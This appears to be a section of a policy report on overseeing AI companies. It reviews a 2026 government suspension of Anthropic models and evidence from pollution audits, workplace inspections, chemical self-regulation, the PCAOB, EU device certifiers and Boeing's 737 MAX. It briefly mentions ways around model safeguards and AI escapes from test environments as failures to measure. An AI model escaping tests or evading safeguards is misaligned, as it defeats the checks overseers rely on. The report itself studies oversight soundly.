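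The costs spread beyond Anthropic. Businesses that had rebuilt customer support or software development around the models had to find replacements overnight. Anthropic's new filter, trained to satisfy the government, blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised other developers to consider whether they needed controls to check their users' nationality.

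Foreign rivals gained from the ban. The Chinese company Zhipu released a new model within a day of the order and presented the ban as proof that customers abroad couldn't rely on American models, according to AI Central's *Investor and Informant*. Zhipu's shares closed 33 percent higher the following Monday. Investors in Anthropic also had to consider a new risk to the company's plan to sell shares to the public, because the government could switch off its models at any time, as Bove (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

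The order also had some benefits. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, quickly report serious ways around its safeguards and supply computing power for official tests. But the company could have made the same promises without a shutdown, and a licensing rule could have required the same of every company.

Anthropic says that American and British government testers, along with private groups, spent weeks before the release trying to break Fable's safeguards, so a lack of testing doesn't explain the episode. The company also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, later judged both the old and the new safeguards to be very strong. The government had no agreed standard for how serious a weakness must be before it withdraws a model, and no procedure for the company to respond to the evidence. It also relied on a finding from Amazon,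 which is a major investor in Anthropic and also sells competing models.

A permanent agency could have repeated Amazon's test on other models before acting. It might also have had a narrower remedy, such as ordering Anthropic to fix the filter while the model stayed available. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. By July, after complaints from AI companies, the administration was considering an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Eastland and Cook. But David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the push for government approval of models had helped Chinese companies catch up.

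Avoiding improvised orders is a benefit of an agency only if the agency would replace them. If Congress created one but left the Commerce Department free to use export controls as before, companies would face both. A formal process would also be slower than a letter, which would matter if the next reported weakness turned out to be dangerous. To allow for urgent cases, a statute could let the agency suspend a model for a few days but require it to publish its evidence, or show it to a judge, before extending the suspension. Under a three-day limit, the government would have had to defend its case against Fable on June 15, about two weeks before it withdrew the order.

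## Field experiments on inspectors and auditors

Outside oversight is worth its cost only if it changes how companies behave, and ordinary records are a poor way to tell whether it does. Inspectors tend to go where something has already gone wrong, so the companies they visit often have worse safety records than others even when the visits help. Records of voluntary schemes can mislead in the other direction. Levine (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, testimony to a House subcommittee, gives the example of the federal Voluntary Protection Programs. A workplace can join and stay in only if its injury rate is below its industry's average, so members would look safe even if membership did nothing.

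Researchers can avoid both problems when companies are chosen at random for checks, or for different kinds of checks. Economists have run experiments like this with pollution auditors and inspectors in India, and a California regulator's random selection of workplaces allowed a similar study of safety inspections. The companies in all three studies already answered to a regulator, so the results show what more or better checking adds, which is not quite the same as what a first inspector would add.

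### Auditors chosen and paid by the plants they audit

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The safeguards look strict on paper: no audit firm may serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files false reports can lose the right to audit.

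*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees, or about $480, for an audit. Proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors could not have been taking all the readings they reported.

With the regulator's cooperation, the researchers ran a trial in 2009 and 2010 that covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half kept the old system. The researchers made four changes for the others:

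- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so a plant could no longer shop for a lenient one or dismiss a strict one.
- They paid auditors from a common pool at a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit. An auditor's income no longer depended on pleasing the plant.
- They had engineering colleges recheck a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning and typically about ten days after the audit.
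- In the second year they paid for accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system. For airborne particles, the table shows the share of readings that fell just below the legal limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it:

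| Who took the reading | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 73% | 39% |
| College rechecking the auditor | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the particle limit, while the colleges found 59 percent of plants above it. Auditors were evidently inventing numbers low enough to pass but not so low as to attract attention. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The reforms cut that share by about four fifths.

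In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when it worked under the new rules, so the trial's results didn't come from attracting more honest people.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. The accuracy bonus seems to have had some effect, because reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary) when it began, while reports under the old system stayed flat. Rechecks also seem to have improved accuracy. Audit firms that had recently had a reading rechecked at an old-system plant reported more accurately at such plants, though the researchers call this evidence tentative.

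They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep a higher fee or pass part of it back to the plant. With rechecks alone, an auditor would still want a reputation for leniency to be rehired. Random assignment would do little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

### From honest reports to cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average effect also depends on a few very dirty plants. It fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

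The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly those far above it. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore exposed mainly the worst polluters to these penalties. The experiment didn't vary the penalties, so this explanation is an inference, but it fits Burnat and Davidson's model, in which an audit reduces harm only if a penalty follows.

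The same weakness could appear in AI oversight. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.005 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. An accurate audit backed only by that fine might change little unless its publication drove away customers or an agency could use its findings to delay a release.

The reform appears to have been cheap. Duflo and colleagues estimated that it cost about $1,300 per plant, including the extra expense to plants, auditors and the regulator. They valued the resulting cleaner air and water at about $7,300 per plant. They describe these figures as far from definitive, partly because they counted the price of pollution equipment but not the cost of running it. The true cost would have to be more than five times their estimate to outweigh the benefit. But the trial lasted only two years, and they warn that the staff who recheck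 audits could eventually start colluding with auditors.

The trial convinced Gujarat's regulator, which approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012, according to 3ie (2019). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* dates the new guidelines to 2015. Neither source is independent of the trial, because 3ie helped pay for the research and the researchers who ran it belong to J-PAL's network.

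### More inspections or better-chosen ones

The same group also tested whether more visits by the regulator's own inspectors would help. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes a sample of 960 heavily polluting plants, 481 of which received extra inspections. Each of these was due one extra visit at the start of the year and had a two in three chance of another in each later quarter. Inspectors did not choose which plants got the extra visits.

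In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found that roughly doubling the rate of inspection improved compliance only slightly. The random visits turned up fewer extreme violators than the visits inspectors chose themselves. When the regulator decided which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times.

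Duflo and colleagues then built a model of how the regulator picks its targets and fitted it to the trial. They estimated that inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate depends on the model because no plants in the trial received extra inspections chosen by the regulator. They also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted and that better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

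This is a reason not to judge an AI agency by how many inspections it carries out. With about five companies to oversee, the agency could easily visit them all, so it would mainly have to choose which models, tests and records to examine. Random sampling would almost certainly have missed Anthropic's three break-ins, whereas an inspector given a tip in May about OpenAI's agents would have known where to look.

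An AI safety agency would have less information for targeting inspections than other regulators do. One federal workplace program sends inspectors to sites whose injury rates are two to four times the American average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. AI companies have no comparable rate, so an agency would depend on incident reports and employees who speak up. Discretion over what to inspect also lets a captured inspector avoid a favored company's worst problems. Choosing some inspections at random would make that harder and would show the agency what its targeted inspections were missing.

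### Safety inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, chose some of its inspections at random from lists of workplaces in dangerous industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012, *Science*) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not chosen. They matched each inspected workplace with one from the same industry and region, taking the closest in size when they had a choice. Because they selected the comparison group this way, the study is slightly weaker than a trial in which chance alone forms both groups.

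The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than company injury logs, because inspections often lead companies to keep fuller logs, which can make it look as if the inspections caused more injuries. In the late 1980s, after federal officials fined a few large factories millions of dollars for poor records, reported injury rates at very large plants more than doubled. Reported AI incidents would probably also rise in a safety agency's first years, even if companies were becoming safer.

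Injuries fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected companies compared with the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. Chance is unlikely to explain either result. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied.

The study found no detectable damage to the companies. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected companies had closed, compared with 5.6 percent of the others. Employment at the inspected companies grew 2.7 percent more, payroll 0.5 percent more and sales 0.2 percent more, but all these differences could be due to chance. The result for sales is much less certain than the one for jobs. The sales data are consistent with anything from a loss of 8.4 percent to a gain of 8.8 percent, so the study can't rule out a substantial cost to some companies.

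In his testimony, Levine estimated the value of the injuries avoided. Workers' compensation cost these companies about $25,000 a year on average, so a 26 percent cut saves roughly $33,000 over five years. An insurer had reported that each dollar of such costs brings another $2 to $5 in lost production, retraining and similar costs. Including these raises the saving to between $98,000 and $197,000 per inspection. A second method, which includes wages that injured workers lose, gives about $230,000. Both estimates are based on the fall in compensation costs. If the harm fell only as much as the number of injuries did, the second estimate would be about $86,000.

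Even $86,000 would probably cover the public cost of a visit. Older regulators spend $240,000 to $440,000 a year per employee, so that amount would pay for roughly 10 to 19 weeks of an inspector's time, and these workplaces had an average of 34 employees. The comparison also omits any benefit from the threat of a visit, which the study could not measure because companies in both groups knew that an inspector might come.

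### How far the results apply to AI companies

The lesson about who hires the auditor applies most directly to AI. OpenAI chose its four evaluators, and it agreed on the scope of METR's Hugging Face review even though METR took no payment. Removing fees would therefore solve only part of the problem. A law that made companies hire licensed verifiers, as the June draft in Congress would have done, would resemble Gujarat's old system if each company could pick its own verifier.

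Random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI than it was in Gujarat, where the trial had 42 audit firms in its first year. Few groups can test a frontier model, and they would keep returning to the same handful of companies. A new evaluator also needs time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest addressing the same problem in financial audits by assigning auditors for longer than a year.

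Rechecks might work better for AI than they did for pollution, because a second team can test the same version of a model, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. The model's answers vary, so both teams would need to run each test many times. If they still got widely different results, the agency would have good reason to question one set.

But the colleges in Gujarat could expose false readings because everyone agreed on how to measure smoke and dirty water. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) surveyed audit systems in finance, health, the environment and other fields and found that nearly all had specific standards. Without a good standard, an honest auditor can miss a serious fault. They note that the federal laboratory that tests facial recognition software went years without measuring how accuracy differed between demographic groups. After outside researchers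 pointed out the problem, the laboratory found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

Raji and colleagues also found that every system they surveyed gave auditors some access to confidential information, while outsiders who study AI have struggled to get it. The inspectors in Gujarat and California had a legal right to enter the sites they inspected. An AI agency without a similar right would be a weaker check than any these experiments tested.

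The size of these effects doesn't apply to AI companies. The California researchers could detect a 9 percent fall in injuries because hundreds of dangerous workplaces have injuries every year. If each of five AI companies had a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, a disaster would occur about every 20 years, and no trial could detect a 9 percent change in that rate.

A trial on AI would have to measure something more common than a catastrophe, such as escapes from test environments or the gap between a company's test results and an outsider's. It could also randomly assign outside checks to some of a company's models or tests and not to others, which would give far more comparisons than assigning them to some of five companies. But it would not show whether a company that has fewer small failures is also less likely to have a catastrophic one.

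## Statistical comparisons of self-policed and outside-inspected industries

Few regulators let researchers choose at random which companies to inspect, so most of the evidence on self-policing comes from comparing companies that joined a program with companies that did not, or an industry before and after inspectors arrived. These comparisons cover more companies and years than the experiments in Gujarat and California, but the groups may have differed from the start for reasons unrelated to inspection.

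Economists have closely compared self-policing and outside inspection in three industries. American chemical makers policed themselves for over a decade and then hired outside auditors. American accounting firms reviewed one another until a public board took over. Medical device makers went to private certifiers in Europe and a government agency in the United States.

### A chemical industry program without inspectors

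In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded at the end of the 1980s with Responsible Care, a set of codes that every member had to adopt.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Members had to keep reducing their waste, but each decided by how much, and a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Every year each company graded its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it, and the industry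 association had never expelled a member for falling short. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." AI companies' safety frameworks work in much the same way.

King and Lenox could test the program because larger American factories have had to report their toxic releases to the government since 1987. They used reports up to 1996 from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. The program had 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is, then measured how far each plant's releases were above or below the amount they estimated was normal for its size and type.

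Companies that joined the program were already dirtier than others in the same line of business, and after 1990 they improved more slowly. In the company-level estimates, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points once the program began, while the rate for members rose by about 2 points.

The main threat to this result is that members and non-members may have differed in ways the data don't capture. For example, members may have reported their releases more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that test relies only on companies that joined or left during the study, and few did. The researchers were therefore more confident that the program had not helped than that it had done harm. Self-policing did not stop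 progress, since the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period.

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) dealt more directly with the differences between joiners and others. To isolate the effect of membership, they used influences that made a company more likely to join but had no direct effect on pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, if New Jersey officials press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, Dow has more reason to join, but the pressure doesn't directly affect pollution at its Louisiana plant. Across 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of that decline.

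This method fails if a company carries cleaner technology from one plant to another, because pressure in New Jersey would then also affect plants in Louisiana. The estimated size of the effect is also unstable. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee. Its average effect was not statistically significant and lay between a 2 percent reduction and a 12 percent increase. The estimates from these studies range from no effect to substantial harm, and none supports the industry's hope of a large reduction.

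For accidents, by contrast, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, applied a similar method to 2,963 plants over the same years and found that members had roughly two thirds fewer accidents than they would have had outside the program. According to their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in the hospital. The slides also put the industry's yearly losses from accidents at $3 billion to $5 billion. Their method assumes that pressure over pollution doesn't affect accidents directly. That may not hold, because a plant that replaces an old process to cut emissions may also become safer.

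If both results are right, a likely reason is the difference in who bears the harm. An explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, so managers want to learn from other members how to prevent one. Pollution mostly harms the neighbors. Shavell's models of liability predict the same pattern. AI companies have a strong self-interest in sharing advice on preventing the theft of their models, but a weaker one in preventing misuse that hurts strangers.

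### Why members could do worse than non-members

King and Lenox suggest several ways a company could promise to pollute less and then fall behind companies that made no such promise, odd as that seems.

A company with a poor record has the most to gain from joining the program. Activists and regulators are more likely to target it, and membership lets it say that it follows accepted industry practice, even in court after an accident. The program had no performance requirement for entry, and nobody could stop such companies from joining.

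A chemical maker could relax after joining Responsible Care, because the program gave every member the same badge. Without it, each company would have responded to public anger in its own way, and outsiders could have judged the careless ones by their response. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's draft contains some evidence of this, because the plants that were already fairly clean were the most likely to pollute more after their owners joined, while some of the dirtiest improved a little. Only about 1 percent of participating plants showed a clear reduction attributable to the program.

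The badge may also have made companies without it look worse. King and Lenox think the program could have focused public attention on non-members, who then cleaned up faster. If so, the program did some good that the association hadn't intended, and comparing members with non-members would understate its total benefit.

The voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed with the White House in September 2026 could have the first two effects. A company with weak safeguards gains as much credit from signing as a company with strong ones, unless outsiders can tell them apart. The accord could hardly have the third effect, because few companies are outside it.

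### Adding certification

Industry spokesmen replied to King and Lenox that the program had changed. By October 2002 it had replaced its old codes and required outside verification of its new security measures, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The association later required every member to hire an independent, accredited audit firm to certify its management of safety, health and the environment. Certification began in 2005, and all members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certification every three years.

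Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, began requiring third-party certification in 2005. This makes it a good test of what an outside check adds to self-management, because the same companies operated first without one and then with one. In an early draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) compared members' air emissions before and after 2005 with those of other chemical plants over the same years. Emissions fell in both groups, but certification did not speed up the fall among members, which continued to pollute more than the others. In the published version, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and again found no statistically significant effect on emissions.

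Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, followed 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant change with third-party certification in how often accidents happened or how severe they were.

A modest benefit may not reach statistical significance, especially for accidents, which are rare. The timing could also obscure a benefit. The association announced certification in 2002, so members may have improved before their first audit, and the data count members that waited until 2007 to be audited as certified from 2005. But certification would look like a success only if these problems were concealing a large improvement.

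The design of the audits is a simpler explanation. Auditors checked that a company had procedures for setting and tracking environmental goals, but they did not measure emissions or require any particular level. A company could pass with a well-documented system and an unambitious target.

Government rules had also expanded to cover most of the activities in Responsible Care, from 13 percent in 1988 to 75 percent by 2002, according to a figure that Vidovic and colleagues cite in their draft. Certifiers were largely checking work that companies had to do anyway. An AI agency that mostly checked duties already in force in California and Illinois would face the same problem.

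Certification has a better record elsewhere. The Responsible Care audits copied ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that also uses outside auditors. Vidovic and colleagues describe two careful studies in which plants certified under ISO 14001 cut pollution more than uncertified plants, and another that found no such link. However, plants choose whether to seek certification, so those that do may already have been planning to improve.

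King still sees a place for industry self-regulation. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he argues that programs work when pressure groups or the threat of government regulation back them and when an impartial evaluator, often a third party, checks compliance. Responsible Care added an outside evaluator but not much of a penalty.

### The accountants and the audit board

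Until 2002, American accounting firms reviewed the quality of one another's audits. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act then gave that job to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board inspects audit firms, not the companies they audit, so its closest equivalent in AI would be an agency that supervises licensed verifiers.

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, asked whether investors trusted company accounts more once the board was inspecting auditors. They measured trust by how much the share price moved over three days when a company announced profits above or below analysts' forecasts. The price moves more for the same surprise if investors believe the numbers.

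The board's inspections started at different times for different auditors, which gave the researchers groups to compare:

- The four largest firms had a limited inspection in 2003 and full yearly ones from 2004, along with other firms that audited more than 100 listed companies. For comparison, Gipper and colleagues used foreign companies listed in the United States whose foreign auditors the board was not yet inspecting.
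- Smaller American firms had their first inspection at some point in a three-year cycle, so those inspected early could be compared with those still waiting.

The market's response to earnings news rose by almost 20 percent among clients of the large inspected firms compared with the foreign companies. A surprise that once moved a share price by 5 percent would now move it by nearly 6. The response also rose significantly among clients of the smaller firms, and investors traded more when clients of inspected firms filed their annual reports. The effect was about as large as the loss of trust that follows a major accounting scandal.

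The main threat to the finding is that much else changed for American companies in those years. The same law forced managers to test their internal controls, and investors may have expected better accounts after Enron whatever Congress did. Gipper and colleagues answer both points well. The effect was stronger among companies exempt from the outside audit of controls, and it was not concentrated among former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, where a reaction to the scandal should have been greatest. The smaller firms' inspections also overlapped very little with the law's other provisions.

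Two of the three researchers had worked with the board, one as a research fellow and one as an economic adviser, although it did not fund the study. More important, they measured what investors believed, and investors who wrongly assumed that inspection had improved the accounts would have reacted in the same way.

Some foreign governments refused to let the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspect auditors in their countries, even when the auditors' clients sold shares in New York. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors the board could inspect with auditors it couldn't. Those open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also manipulated their reported profits less. The two groups had shown no observable difference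 before the board existed.

Lamoreaux's result held both in countries that had their own audit regulator and in those that had none. In the accounting research, this is the closest evidence on what an independent agency would add to AI companies' self-management, since it suggests that a second, independent inspector can make a difference where one is already at work. However, governments that shut out American inspectors may differ from others in ways that began to matter only after 2002, such as tightening their own audit rules more slowly.

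Benefits also seem to have spread beyond the audits the board was responsible for. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) studied companies from 55 countries that had no American listing but shared an auditor with companies that did. These companies' audits improved more after the board first inspected the auditor than they had under the threat of inspection alone. If AI companies reacted similarly, an agency that examined one model might improve the testing of others.

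DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found results consistent with inspectors prompting auditors to fix faults in how they examine clients' controls. They also gave reasons to expect otherwise. The PCAOB doesn't choose the audits it inspects at random, so the faults it finds may not be typical of the audit firm's work. Auditors may also resist fixing them, because a stricter audit costs the client more and may end in an unfavorable report, either of which can drive the client away. Companies still choose and pay the auditors the PCAOB inspects, so inspections work against the incentive that the Gujarat experiment removed.

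### Critics and attempts to abolish the board

The board has had critics for most of its existence. Gipper and colleagues quote a 2010 press account that called it slow, secretive and weak, much like the system it had replaced. They also quote accounting scholars who in 2009 called its inspections "inefficient and dysfunctional." These complaints could be valid even if the board raises trust in accounts on average, since none of the studies compares its benefits with the cost of the extra work it causes.

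In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and moved its duties to the SEC. The Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision didn't belong in a budget bill, and senators dropped it. In July the SEC pushed out the board's chair, Erica Williams, and it later approved a smaller 2026 budget for the board.

Supporters of the transfer argued that the SEC could do the same work without a separate organization, while opponents feared the loss of experienced inspectors. No study can settle this, because nobody has tried inspection by the SEC, and the measured gains come from comparing the board with peer review or with no inspection. An AI agency could face the same threat, since its budget and leadership would be at risk in any year when no disaster had reminded Congress of the need for it.

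### Medical devices in Europe and America

In the European Union, the maker of a high-risk medical device hires a notified body, a private organization that a national government has approved to examine designs and factories. According to Brundage and colleagues, the manufacturer declares that its product meets the rules, the notified body reviews the design and tests, and government authorities make spot checks and can order a recall. In the United States, the FDA itself decides whether a device can be sold, and for the riskiest devices it usually asks for clinical evidence of effectiveness. For many years, Europe required only that a device be safe and perform as its maker intended.

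Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of rates of safety issues and reporting of trial outcomes for medical devices*, followed 309 new heart, orthopedic and neurological devices that reached the European market from 2005 to 2010. Of the 232 that Europe approved first, 27 percent later had a safety alert or recall. Of the 77 that the FDA approved first, 14 percent did. After adjustment for other differences, the devices approved first in Europe had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls, but there were only 11 cases among the devices the FDA approved first, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 6.2.

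The main threat to the comparison is that manufacturers chose where to apply first. A company with a risky device or thin evidence had good reason to start in Europe, so some of the gap may reflect differences in the devices rather than the certifiers. The distinction matters less for patients, because a system that attracts weaker products and approves them still exposes people to them.

Of the 206 devices in the study that both systems approved, 129 went on sale in Europe first. *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (Makower, Meer and Denend, 2010) reports a survey of more than 200 device companies, which said that high-risk devices took an average of 54 months from first contact with the FDA to approval, compared with 11 months in Europe. Industry groups backed the survey, and only about a fifth of the companies that received it replied. Companies with a grievance were probably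 more likely to reply, so the true gap may be smaller.

The worst failure of the European system was a fraud by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which sold silicone breast implants under a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. TÜV Rheinland audited PIP's quality system during pre-announced visits. PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid the evidence before auditors came. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusually many ruptures. By then hundreds of thousands of women had the implants. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records unless it had evidence that something was wrong.

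France's government inspectors took years to act, and the FDA has also made serious mistakes. In 2005 it cleared a DePuy metal hip without a clinical trial because the device resembled older ones, and DePuy recalled it worldwide in 2010. But FDA inspectors who visited PIP's factory in 2000, when the company wanted to sell saline implants in America, found serious manufacturing faults, and the agency sent PIP a public warning letter.

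After the PIP breast implant scandal, the European Commission recommended surprise audits at least once every three years, and a stricter law took effect in 2021. Too few notified bodies, the organizations that certify medical devices, were available to recertify every product in time, so in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines to as late as 2028. Lawmakers who want licensed private verifiers for AI would face a similar shortage at the start.

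### Where outside inspection earned its cost

All three industries had outside checkers by the end, but the checkers had very different jobs:

| | Chemical certifiers | Audit board | European device certifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the checker | The company | Congress, by law | The manufacturer |
| What the checker examines | Management procedures | Finished audits and the firm's methods | Designs, test results and quality systems |
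| Penalty for failing | Loss of certificate, possible expulsion | Fines or a ban from auditing listed companies | Loss of the right to sell |
| Measured result | No detectable change in pollution or accidents | Almost 20 percent stronger response to earnings news | 27 percent of devices with an alert or recall, compared with 14 percent for those the FDA approved first |

The audit board has the best evidence in its favor. It has a legal right of entry, examines completed work and can punish the failures it finds. The chemical certifiers are the clearest case of oversight that mainly added cost, since companies paid for audits of their headquarters and plants every three years and researchers found no improvement. Medical devices went through one of two outside checks, one public and one private. Those that went through the public check had about half the rate of alerts and recalls before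 adjustment, but patients waited longer for them, and nobody has measured the lower rate and the longer wait on a common scale.

The European certifiers could take a product off the market, but that power was not enough to make them effective. They depended on manufacturers for their fees and saw what manufacturers chose to show them. If a company hired an AI verifier that read its test reports without rerunning any tests, the verifier would be in much the same position as TÜV Rheinland at PIP, even if the law let it block a release.

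As with the experiments, the size of these effects can't be carried over to AI. King and Lenox could study the chemical industry only because the government had required every large plant to report its releases in the same form since before the program began. They note that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI companies don't always report incidents, and when they do, they use different definitions. To let others judge its work, an agency would have to settle those definitions and start collecting reports before its first inspection.

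## Case histories from aviation, nuclear power and offshore drilling

Aircraft makers, nuclear plant operators and offshore drillers all manage their own safety from day to day under an outside regulator, the arrangement legislators propose for AI. Each industry has had disasters that led to official investigations. Investigators can demand emails, test records and sworn testimony, so their reports show in detail how a company and its regulator both missed a danger.

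### How Boeing's staff certify Boeing's aircraft

The FAA's delegation to aircraft manufacturers is more than 50 years old. The current program, Organization Designation Authorization, dates from 2005. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) and View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power* describe how it works:

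1. Boeing applies for approval of a design, and the FAA decides which checks to delegate. It is supposed to keep anything new or critical to safety.
2. Boeing's ordinary engineers run tests and prepare evidence that the design meets the FAA's rules.
3. A separate unit inside Boeing judges that evidence. Its members, known at the time of the MAX as authorized representatives, act legally for the FAA, but Boeing employs and pays them.
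4. The FAA reviews the unit's work, concentrating on the greatest risks, and issues a type certificate for the design.
5. Boeing also needs a production certificate, which confirms that it can build the approved design repeatedly.
6. Each finished airplane needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design and is safe to fly. When the FAA allows it, Boeing's unit issues these as well.

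In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft. The FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing has more than 40,000 engineers, according to View from the Wing, a travel blog that supports delegating this work to manufacturers.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model. The MAX's larger engines changed how the airplane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically when a sensor showed that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the airplane had two. In October 2018, a faulty sensor made MCAS push down the nose of a Lion Air jet more than 20 times before the jet crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines jet crashed in much the same way in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

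In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had only 47 employees, according to World of Aviation.

Some of Boeing's authorized representatives knew about the danger. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew of the test, and House investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2015, a representative asked whether one faulty sensor could make MCAS malfunction, but Boeing kept the one-sensor design. In 2016, a representative questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly.

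Boeing also played down MCAS. In 2013, its staff agreed to describe it as an addition to existing software, because presenting it as new might mean more certification work and pilot training. In March 2016, managers approved a more powerful version. Hours later, the FAA granted Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who approved the removal didn't learn of the more powerful version until after the Lion Air crash.

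Some of these failures to report broke no rule, because representatives had no general duty to pass their concerns to the FAA. They also had reason to keep quiet, since 39 percent of those who replied to a Boeing survey in November 2016 said they had experienced undue pressure. People inside the company found the fault, but their warning never reached anyone outside who could insist on a change. A law that licensed private verifiers for AI could have the same weakness unless it required them to report serious concerns directly to the agency.

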